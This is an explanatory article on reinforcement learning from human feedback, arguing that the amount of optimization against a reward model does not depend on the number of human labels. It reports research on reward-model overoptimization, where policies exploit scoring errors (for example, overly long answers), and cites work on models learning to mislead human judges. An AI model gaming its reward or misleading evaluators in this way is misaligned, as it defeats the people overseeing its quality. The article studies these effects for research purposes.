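# Why reward models separate optimization pressure from the number of human labels

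## How preference training uses human labels, and the question this raises

Preference training adjusts an AI system to produce responses people prefer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, apply it after a first stage of training on large amounts of text. The first stage produces a model that writes fluently but has no particular tendency to be helpful, polite or brief. Nobody can write down a formula for those qualities, but most people can tell which of two answers has more of them. Preference training turns such judgments into a numerical score and then trains the model to score highly. It is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things out and receives a reward for what works.

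Preference training has three steps. Human judges take part only in the first, where they compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. Each judgment is a label, and the number of labels collected is the label budget, written M. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to these comparisons, so that it predicts which response a judge would prefer and returns a score. Finally, they train the original model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

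### Comparing, fitting, optimizing

In the first step, a labeller reads a prompt and two responses to it, then chooses the better response. Developers ask for a choice because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course, people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. The format of the choice varies. Labellers for early versions of Claude used an eight-point scale with no middle, so they had to favour one response. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, could declare a tie. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers side by side during ordinary use. Most developers then keep only which response won and discard the degree of preference. Lambert estimates that a typical contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000, and the buyer throws away much of the first batches while the two sides agree on what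 they are looking for.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives response A the score a and response B the score b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

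If a = 2 and b = 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a judge will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result because, as Lambert stresses in *Reward Modeling*, only the gap matters. A gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

To fit the model, developers compare these predictions with what people chose. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over all M labels, so a choice that was assigned a low probability affects the parameters more than one that was assigned a high probability. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts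 its internal state into a single number. It produces this number for any response, including the vast majority that no person has seen.

In the third step, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers can repeat this cycle for as long as they are willing to pay for computing. Optimization pressure is how strongly training favours high-scoring responses. Possible measures include the number of training steps and the distance the policy has moved from where it began.

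### Paying once for human judgment

The reward model amortizes the labels, which means that developers collect a set of human judgments once, then reuse the model fitted to them for any number of new evaluations.

The alternative is to have a person rate every response the policy produces. If the policy produces a million responses during training and each takes a minute to rate, the ratings take about 16,700 hours, or some eight years of full-time work for one person, and training has to wait for them. If the developers instead buy 20,000 comparisons at two minutes each, they pay for about 670 hours of human work once, and the reward model rates the million responses. Training ten times as long would then require ten times as much human labour under the first scheme and no more under the second. In general, if a human judgment costs h, one scoring by the reward model costs c, and there are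 M human comparisons and N responses to score, the first scheme costs hN and the second costs hM + cN. Longer training increases N, which in the second scheme is multiplied only by the small price c.

The reward model was introduced to reduce the amount of human feedback that training needs. The method in its present form began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, a joint effort of the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. Their policies played Atari video games and moved simulated robots, and needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience to learn. They wrote that having a person supply the reward throughout would have been "prohibitively expensive". Other researchers had already trained systems on human feedback. In some of those experiments the system learned only while a trainer was present and responding; in others it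 learned a reward function, but for much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this earlier work and claimed that their contribution was to extend it to modern neural networks and harder tasks.

Their labellers watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds on average. The researchers fitted the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, but assumed a 10% chance that the labeller had answered at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when the right choice is obvious. This assumption caps the predicted probability that a labeller will prefer a given clip at 95%, however wide the gap in scores. Labelling, fitting and policy training all ran at the same time, so the labellers kept receiving clips of the policy's newest behaviour.

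On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 labels were enough for policies to perform nearly as well as those trained on the task's true reward. Results were mixed on the seven Atari games, which took 5,500 human labels each. In the driving game Enduro, the policy did better than one trained by a comparable algorithm on the real score, apparently because labellers rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level. Agents also learned behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned repeated backflips from 900 labels, a two-legged one learned to run on a single leg from 800, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with the other cars from about 1,300.

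In the last case, the policy saw 4 million frames of the game, about 3,000 for every human judgment. Across all the experiments, Christiano and colleagues reported that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions, and that the learned reward model cut the human interaction required by "roughly 3 orders of magnitude".

They also calculated that one Atari run used about $25 of computing, and that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already comparable, they concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns. At those prices, a developer who wanted ten times the optimization would have had to spend more on computing without spending more on labels.

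Long answers to hard questions, though, cost much more to judge than two-second clips. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues paid people $1.50 to $3 per answer to check a language model's answers about passages of some 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), allowing three minutes for each. That is 200 to 400 times what a label cost in 2017. The comparison is rough because they were buying evaluations of a finished policy rather than labels for a reward model, but careful reading costs about the same whatever the purpose. The incentive to reuse a judgment grows with its cost.

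### The argument from slow and costly feedback

The sources agree that human judgment is expensive. Wen and colleagues say this is why developers optimize against a cheaper stand-in for human ratings. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes humans as "too expensive to query during training", and the book's Manning edition counts the cost and complexity of collection among the two main challenges of preference data. None of these sources concludes that the cost keeps optimization weak.

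Some people do infer that developers cannot optimize a policy hard against human judges, because human feedback is slow and expensive. This argument appears mostly in informal discussions among people who follow AI safety, when they debate whether AI systems will become much better than people at changing minds. Those who doubt that they will point out that present systems get almost no practice on live humans and learn about people from text and reward models. This material, they say, might teach a system to predict what someone believes without teaching it how to change that belief. To train that skill, a developer would need either a good automatic substitute for human listeners, which the doubters do not expect to see, or a very large paid crowd. Some go further and hold that nobody can measure at scale how persuasive a response was, so training has no signal to optimize. Others accept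 that reinforcement learning could improve persuasion but expect the long feedback loop to slow progress. They expect superhuman ability much earlier in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work immediately.

The simplest form of the argument has a gap, because hard optimization requires a great many evaluations but people don't have to make them all. Christiano and colleagues built their method on this point. More careful doubters know about reward models but deny that a model fitted to an affordable number of labels is a good enough substitute for a listener. Their objection is about the quality of the score, so the price and speed of labels can't settle it.

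Some people in AI safety hold the opposite view, that persuasion is unusually easy to train. An attempt at persuasion can take only minutes, and a developer can soon find out whether it worked by testing two versions of an advertisement against each other, or by paying people to talk to the system and report their opinions afterwards. Developers could afford to do this at scale. At $20 an hour, $100 million pays for 5 million hours, or 30 million ten-minute conversations. On this view, feedback is plentiful, and persuasion suits machine learning better than tasks whose results take months to appear.

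The commercial evidence supports this side on volume. Lambert reports that Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within some eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to businesses. But as proponents of the optimistic estimate admit, what people say they believe just after a conversation may differ from what they really believe, and may change within a week. Data on lasting changes of mind or on changed behaviour are much harder to get. The two camps are therefore closer than they look, since plenty of feedback is for sale and the remaining doubt is whether the kind available in bulk measures the right thing.

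The forecast that AI systems would remain poor persuaders has since turned out to be wrong. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, in which AI systems outperformed human persuaders ranging from laypeople to experts with strong incentives to win. The researchers traced the advantage to how quickly the systems put forward large amounts of information. After coaching, expert humans could tie with an AI system limited to human speed and message length. A model might acquire speed and wide knowledge without any optimization against human judges, so this result does not refute the argument about labels.

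The argument from costly feedback combines two questions. The first is whether the number of labels limits the amount of optimization, so that a developer with few labels has to stop training sooner or train more gently. The second is whether it limits the effect of that optimization on people who read the responses. The answers can differ. For example, a developer might fit a reward model to a few hundred careless labels and train the policy against it for a month. The policy would change a great deal despite the shortage of labels, and its score would probably rise, but human readers might find its responses worse than before.

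Answering the second question requires knowing what contributes to a high score. Wen and colleagues distinguish the reward model's score, which the policy trains on, from a human judge's approval and from the response's real quality. Approval is the rating a judge with limited time would give the response, whether or not it is good. Real quality is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. Reward-model error is the difference between the reward model's score and the judge's approval. Judge error is the difference between the judge's approval and the response's real quality.

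## Why the amount of optimization does not depend on the number of labels

How long to train the policy against the reward model is a separate decision from how many labels to buy, and computing power is the main limit on training time. A developer with few labels can therefore train as long and as aggressively as a developer with many. None of the four common measures of the amount of optimization includes the label budget M.

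### Four measures of optimization

The simplest measure of optimization is the number of training steps. In each step, the policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy. An episode is one response, written and scored, so a run of 1,000 steps with 128 responses per step contains 128,000 episodes. Step counts are hard to compare between runs because the developer's settings can make each step change the policy a lot or very little.

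KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, however many steps that took. It compares the optimized policy with the reference policy, which is the policy before optimization:

KL = average of log [ P_optimized(response) / P_reference(response) ]

The average is over the optimized policy's responses. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of 0. If the optimized policy's responses are typically 20 times as likely under it as under the reference policy, the KL divergence is log 20, or about 3 nats. The number of labels does not appear in the formula, which contains only the two policies.

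Best-of-n optimizes without any training. The developer draws n responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n means stronger selection, so n measures the amount of optimization.

The last measure is the gain in proxy reward, the score given by the reward model that the developer is optimizing against. The gain is the optimized policy's average score minus the reference policy's. Labels affect the gain indirectly, because the reward model is trained on them. But the gain can be much larger after a long optimization run than after a short one, even with the same reward model and the same labels.

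### Selecting the best of n responses

For best-of-n, researchers usually convert n into KL divergence with a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Each response the reference policy could write has a value u, the fraction of the policy's responses that score lower. For a single random draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, high values are more likely, and the density of u is n × u^(n−1). This density is also the ratio of a response's probability under best-of-n sampling to its probability under the reference policy, so the KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over best-of-n responses. Log u averages −1/n over those responses, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

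With n = 1,000, the formula gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. With n = 60,000, it gives about 10.0. A developer who moves from the first to the second generates and scores 60 times as many responses but collects no new labels. The derivation uses only the ranking of the responses, so the result is the same for a reward model fitted to 100,000 labels as for one fitted to 100. It would also be the same for a model that assigned a random number to every possible response, as long as no two responses shared a number.

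The formula is an upper limit on the KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, disproved the common claim that it is exact. Their counterexample is a policy with two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. As n increases, best-of-n returns the good output almost every time, and the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the same response is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws. If no single response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,000, a δ of five in a billion keeps the error below 0.01 nats. Answers of several sentences usually have probabilities low enough for the formula to be nearly exact, but one-word answers often don't. The correction depends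 on the probabilities of the responses, but still not on M.

Beirami and colleagues also showed that the reward model scores the best-of-n response higher than a new sample from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time. At n = 1,000, this limit is 99.9%. The formula doesn't measure how often a person would agree with the reward model's scores.

### The simulation by Gao, Schulman and Hilton

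Measuring how optimization affects approval requires a judge to rate many responses at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense by simulating the judge. They took a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which they called the gold model, and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. The model came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of GPT-3 described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

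The gold model compared pairs of responses and always marked the one it scored higher, which produced 100,000 synthetic labels. The researchers held back 10,000 of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They recorded the gold reward throughout but did not use it to optimize the policy.

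As optimization continued, the proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. This last stage, where more proxy reward comes with less gold reward, is overoptimization. Two curves described the gold reward R well. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the reward of the initial policy to zero:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

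In both curves, α controls the early rise and β controls the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly, returning to its starting level at about 2.7 times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Its slope is infinite at zero, so the researchers doubt that it holds for very small distances. They chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

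Averages over many prompts hide a lot of noise. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 1,000 was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55.

Each curve uses one fixed set of labels and covers many different amounts of optimization. The number of labels can change α and β, and proxies fitted to more labels reached higher gold rewards, but the number of labels does not limit d, the amount of optimization.

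The simulation is several years old and its models are small by present standards. Gao and colleagues also warned that a gold model and its proxies may resemble each other more than a proxy resembles a person. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) later reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models, including in runs where a quarter of the labels were made wrong to imitate disagreement among real labellers.

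An earlier paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), tested this with real people. It trained several policies against one reward model, each to a different strength, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labellers' preference fell while the reward model's prediction kept rising, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. The labels used to train the reward model were the same in every case.

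### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence works as a scale for optimization only within a single method. A policy at 20 nats can't be assumed to be twice as optimized as one at 10 if different methods produced them. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gain in gold reward, and far more before the gold reward began to fall.

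The two methods move the policy in different ways. Best-of-n always draws from the original policy, and its KL divergence grows roughly with log n, so each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and the changes accumulate. Without a penalty on distance, KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. The experiments by Coste and colleagues show how far apart the scales lie. Their best-of-n search stopped at n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, because of the computing cost. Most of their reinforcement learning runs stayed below 150 nats, but some went beyond it. To reach 150 nats by best-of-n, a developer would need more than 10^65 responses per prompt. (They also calculated the two distances differently, so the comparison is only rough.)

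KL divergence is an imperfect measure of optimization. A policy can switch between two equally good phrasings, for instance, which adds KL divergence without adding any reward. A well-aimed change can also alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

Gain in proxy reward is a better measure for comparing methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning lagged at first and then peaked at a higher gold reward. But two reward models may use different scales. Anyone who claims that one policy has undergone more optimization than another therefore needs to name the measure, the method and the reward model.

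### The argument for separating the two quantities

The argument has two premises. The first, which follows from amortization, is that a reward model can score a response without a person. In Lambert's account, the reward model replaces the environment of ordinary reinforcement learning. Just as a chess program can play another million games without asking anyone who won, a policy can write another million responses without asking anyone to judge them.

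The second premise is that the optimizing algorithm receives scores and nothing else from the human side. In the usual form of training, it searches for the policy that maximizes

average score − λ × KL

where λ is a penalty weight that the developer chooses (most papers write it as β). The labels affect this expression only through the scores. The algorithm has no access to how many labels lie behind a score, and it adjusts the policy in the same way for a score based on ample evidence as for one that is little better than a guess.

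If both premises hold, the amount of optimization depends on how much computing the developer pays for and on the rule for stopping, which may be a number of steps, a limit on KL divergence or a value of λ. The last two can have similar effects. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the run early, although they cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

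One objection is that labels could affect the amount of optimization through the size of the scores. The policy that maximizes the expression above has a known form:

P_optimized(response) is proportional to P_reference(response) × e^(score/λ)

A reward model trained on few labels may make low-confidence predictions, with scores that lie close together. Then score/λ varies less between responses, and training settles closer to the reference policy. The developer can cancel this effect by lowering λ. If every score is halved, for example, halving λ leaves score/λ unchanged and restores the original amount of optimization. The exception is a reward model that gives every response the same score, because then there is nothing to optimize.

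Two developers, one with 1,000 labels and one with 100,000, can both train for 10,000 steps or both stop at 10 nats. This does not imply that the two policies will be equally good, or that people will like either of them.

### Labels and episodes in published pipelines

A reward model can score far more responses than there are labels in its training data. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on labels for 46,000 prompts, with one pair of responses for each. For best-of-n, they generated and scored 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. That is 12.5 million responses, or about 270 per label. They report that this took about 700 hours on a graphics processor. Their labels came from a gold model, but the ratio would be the same with an equal number of human labels.

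Labelling and optimization also used separate resources in summarization. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, and collecting the training set took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Reinforcement learning for their larger policy took about 320 days on a graphics processor. Doubling the length of that run would have taken more processor time but no more labelling.

Some recent pipelines use no human preference labels while the policy trains. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of why language models flatter their users, each run lasted 1,000 steps with 128 responses per step. Another language model scored all 128,000 responses against a written rubric. The study repeated this under 41 conditions, for more than 5 million episodes in total. Its prompts came from two well-known collections of human comparisons, but the training did not use people's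 choices. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes policy training on 1.25 million prompts assembled without human annotators. One pass through them in batches of 1,024 takes about 1,220 steps, and a typical run took 48 hours on 32 processors.

The largest figures come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company generated over 100 million episodes in four weeks of reinforcement learning. For the conversational part of training, it collected human judgments every two weeks on 200 to 300 prompts, with five annotators for each pair of responses. At one pair per prompt, that is 1,000 to 1,500 judgments per round. The episode total also includes coding and other tasks where a program can check the result, but even if only 1% of the episodes were conversation, there would be hundreds of them for every judgment in a round.

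### Hard cases

If a person rates every response, the first premise fails and labels do limit optimization. To choose the best of 1,000 responses, a person would have to read all 1,000 for every prompt. At a minute each, that would take almost 17 hours and yield about 5.9 nats of optimization. Reaching 10 nats would take 1,000 hours per prompt. The developer could get somewhat more optimization from the ratings by training on them several times, but every new response would need a new rating. People who argue that slow feedback keeps optimization weak are right when a person rates every response.

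Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a harder test, because it has no separate reward model to query. It starts from the formula for the best policy given above and solves it for the score:

score = λ × log [ P_optimized(response) / P_reference(response) ] + a constant

The developer puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward model's score. The formula depends only on the gap between two scores, so the constant cancels. Training then adjusts the policy directly so that its implied scores predict the judges' choices. In the basic method, the policy writes no new responses during training, and every step uses labels. One pass through the data takes a number of steps proportional to M, so the step count and the label count are linked unless the developer makes several passes.

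A separate parameter, λ, controls the strength of the optimization. Suppose judges prefer A to B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. With λ = 0.5, the policy matches this gap when its odds of writing A rather than B rise by a factor of e^2, or about 7. With λ = 0.1, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. The labels are the same in both cases. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) trained a policy on only 175 comparisons of film-review text at several values of λ.

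Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether overoptimization occurs without a separate reward model. They trained policies of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, with seven values of λ and a single set of comparisons. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the data set. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rate rose and then fell. When the penalty was weak, most runs performed best after a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest, while KL divergence kept growing. The reinforcement learning curve from the 2022 simulation fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well. The largest policy showed little or no overoptimization under one of the methods, which aims for a fixed gap between the two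 responses instead of an ever larger one.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the labels constrain the policy. If a prompt has three possible responses, and one judge preferred the first to the second while another preferred the reverse, a policy that splits its probability evenly between those two fits the labels perfectly. So does a policy that nearly always writes the third, which no judge has seen. Real prompts have vastly more than three possible responses. In DPO, the policy's own implied scores stand in imperfectly for the judge, and training can over-optimize them just as it can over-optimize a separate reward model.

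In the remaining case, a developer uses human evaluations to decide when to stop training. Reflection AI kept its preference training runs short and had people evaluate the results regularly, partly to catch responses that scored well for bad reasons. It had reason to do this, because performance under its first recipe peaked early and then collapsed. Human judgment affects the amount of optimization here because it is part of the stopping rule. But the effect depends on what the evaluators conclude, and a reliable conclusion doesn't take many evaluations. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 60% to 50%. The same 1,000 comparisons would be enough after a run of 100,000 episodes or 100 million. Developers who don't have the budget for such checks may well optimize more, since they won't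 know that the responses have started to get worse.

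## What more labels change when the optimization is held fixed

A simple model shows how much the accuracy of a reward model matters when the amount of optimization is fixed. Write the proxy reward of a response as

proxy reward = X + Z

where X is the judge's approval and Z is the reward-model error. A developer who selects for a high total gets some extra approval and some extra error. More labels usually make the errors smaller, so more of the same selection goes into approval.

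### How selection divides between approval and error

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind it. In the simplest, regressional Goodhart, anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The tallest candidates are probably better players than average, but less exceptional at basketball than they are in height.

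To calculate the division, suppose that X and Z are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. The best prediction of approval from the proxy reward is then a straight line through zero. Its slope is the covariance of X with X + Z, divided by the variance of X + Z. Because X and Z are independent, the covariance is Var(X) and the variance is Var(X) + Var(Z). The expected approval of a response with proxy reward c is therefore

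c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Gao and colleagues prove this formula and interpret it to mean that optimization is split between approval and noise in proportion to their variances. They also show that the formula holds approximately when the error is not normally distributed but stays within narrow bounds.

Suppose Var(X) = 1 and the developer keeps the best of 1,000 responses. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The proxy's standard deviation is √(1 + Var(Z)), and approval makes up 1/(1 + Var(Z)) of the proxy's gain. Multiplying the three numbers gives an expected gain in approval of 3.24/√(1 + Var(Z)).

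| Var(Z) | Share of the gain that is approval | Random pairs ranked as the judge would rank them | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 65% | 7.25 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 85% | 3.62 | 2.90 |

The selection is the same in all three rows, at 1,000 responses or about 5.9 nats. Only the reward model's accuracy differs, and the most accurate model yields twice as much approval as the least accurate.

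The gain is also largest when measured by the least accurate reward model, because its errors spread the scores out. Dividing all of its scores by a constant would make the gain more realistic, but the same response would still score highest.

Extra computing can make up for a poor reward model, but very inefficiently. To gain 2.29 in approval with the reward model in the first row, the developer would need to choose the best of about 4 million responses instead of 1,000. A gain of 2.90 would take more than 10 billion responses.

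The number of labels needed to move down the table depends on where the errors come from. If they come only from averaging too few noisy ratings, Var(Z) is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, so each row needs four times as many ratings as the row above. A fourth row, with Var(Z) = 0.0625, would add only about 0.25 to the gain in approval. Even a perfect reward model would raise the gain to only 3.24.

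The table assumes a normal distribution for convenience. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) plots a gold model's scores for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and in all four cases the scores have a longer tail on the low side. Excellent responses may therefore be rarer than a normal curve predicts, and selection would then gain less than the table suggests.

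### The experiment on the number of labels

Reward models are neural networks, and their errors shrink less predictably than the error of an average. In their simulation, where a gold model stands in for the judge, Gao and colleagues kept the proxy at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons it was trained on. They then optimized a policy against each version with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, they also tried every combination of label count and reward-model size. More labels led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization.

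Below about 2,000 comparisons, though, the labels made almost no difference. Accuracy was measured by the average penalty on comparisons held back from training. A model that gives every response a 50% chance of winning has a penalty of log 2, or 0.693. Reward models fitted to 2,000 comparisons had a penalty of 0.686, barely better than chance, and those fitted to 8,000 had a penalty of 0.655. The same threshold appeared in the gold rewards. With very few labels, the response that the reward model ranked highest out of 1,000 was hardly better than a random one.

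Above the threshold, reward models of every size improved with more labels, and larger ones generally improved faster. The threshold was not much lower for larger models. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so the researchers warn that it may be peculiar to their set-up. The threshold is also not a general minimum, because simulated robots in work by Christiano and colleagues learned their tasks from 700 labels.

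Reward models fitted to few labels also get fewer training steps, which could have explained the threshold. To check, the researchers made four training passes over the same 2,000 comparisons. The loss fell only to 0.684, and the gold reward did not change. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of steps, gave a substantially higher gold reward.

The researchers did not find a formula for the effect of label count. The coefficients α and β, which control the early rise and later decline of gold reward, changed smoothly with the size of the reward model but less regularly with the number of labels. (Aouad and colleagues have since proposed a law, based on runs with 600 to 300,000 comparisons.) The researchers also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization about equally well, whether their accuracy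 comes from size or from labels.

### Why independent noise does not explain the decline

The variance-share formula explains why a policy gains less approval than its proxy reward suggests, but not overoptimization, in which approval falls. The share is always positive, so a response with a higher proxy reward always has a higher expected approval. With Var(Z) = 4, the developer loses four fifths of the proxy gain to noise, but approval keeps rising as n grows. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward eventually fell in their simulation, so they conclude that either the noise violates the formula's assumptions or another mechanism is at work.

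The assumptions fail if extreme errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats the measure as the sum of the goal and an independent discrepancy. Normally distributed discrepancies produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law. But if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

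Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how the average approval of responses scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of approval and has a much heavier tail, average approval returns to the level of the unoptimized policy, because almost every very high score comes from an enormous error and these responses are, on average, no better than the rest. If the error is independent and its tail is thin enough, as with a normal distribution, average approval rises without limit, provided that approval has no upper bound.

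Existing reward models don't seem to have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues used an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have moved the policy more than 13 nats while raising its average score by less than 0.03. This evidence is indirect because they could observe scores but not errors, and incomplete because no search can cover all possible responses.

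They think the decline in the 2022 simulation came from dependence between error and approval, although they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails. Dependence can do harm even if the reward model is right on average at every level of approval. In an example adapted from a footnote in their paper, approval has a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores responses more than one standard deviation from the mean exactly right, but its scores for the remaining, ordinary responses contain a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Responses with a proxy reward of at least 1 have an average approval of about 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the average to about 0.34, because ordinary responses with large positive errors then greatly outnumber the excellent ones.

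### Errors outside the labelled responses

Optimization produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from. Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting failure extremal Goodhart. When the measure takes extreme values, its old relationship with the goal may no longer hold. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases.

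Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of the decline in gold reward. They give the example of answer length. Suppose that approval rises with length up to 400 words and falls beyond that, but every labelled answer is 50 to 200 words long. Within that range the longer answer tends to win, so the reward model learns that longer is better. Optimization then leads the policy to write 800-word answers, which get top scores from the reward model even though the judge dislikes them. The researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

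More labels on short answers would help a little. Adding 50 words helps less at 150 words than at 50, and with enough comparisons a reward model might learn that trend. Manheim and Garrabrant list too few observations among the causes of extremal Goodhart, and note that it is hard to find the true shape of a relationship from a limited range. But even a reward model that is perfect within the range can fail beyond it if the relationship changes there. In their example, wind speed is related to height in one way near the ground and in another way above a certain layer of the atmosphere, so no number of measurements near the ground would reveal the change.

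*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a related problem by splitting the reward into two parts:

reward = w × acceptability + (1 − w) × spurious feature

The preference data reward the spurious feature, but it has no real connection with whether a response is acceptable in use. The weight w measures how good the reward model is. In this example, the reference policy writes two responses equally often. The first is acceptable 80% of the time and lacks the spurious feature (a value of 0). The second is acceptable 50% of the time and has the feature (a value of 1). So before optimization, 65% of responses are acceptable.

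With w = 0.6, the rewards are 0.48 and 0.70. If the developer optimizes with a penalty weight λ of 0.1, the policy writes the second response about 90% of the time, and only 53% of responses are acceptable. With w = 0.8, the rewards are 0.64 and 0.60. At the same penalty weight, the policy writes the first response about 60% of the time, and 68% of responses are acceptable. Optimization that was harmful with the first reward model is useful with the better one. More labels can raise w if they include responses that have the feature but are unacceptable, or that lack it but are acceptable.

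### Why low average error is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on responses like those it learned from. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2024) proved that a low average error on the training distribution does not guarantee that optimizing against the reward model will produce a good policy. The average gives little weight to rare responses, which optimization can make common.

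Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and a reward model is exactly right except on one kind of response, which makes up one in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses. The judge's approval of these responses is 0, but the reward model scores them 1, higher than any other response. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.01. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 10 responses will get a bad one about 0.1% of the time. This rises to 63% with 10,000 responses and 99.8% with 60,000.

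In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) quantify the possible damage by comparing the policy a developer gets with a better policy the developer would like to have. Their result uses the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, ε², and a coverage number, C. C is the ratio of a response's probability under the better policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the better policy's responses. A large C means the reference policy rarely writes the responses the developer wants.

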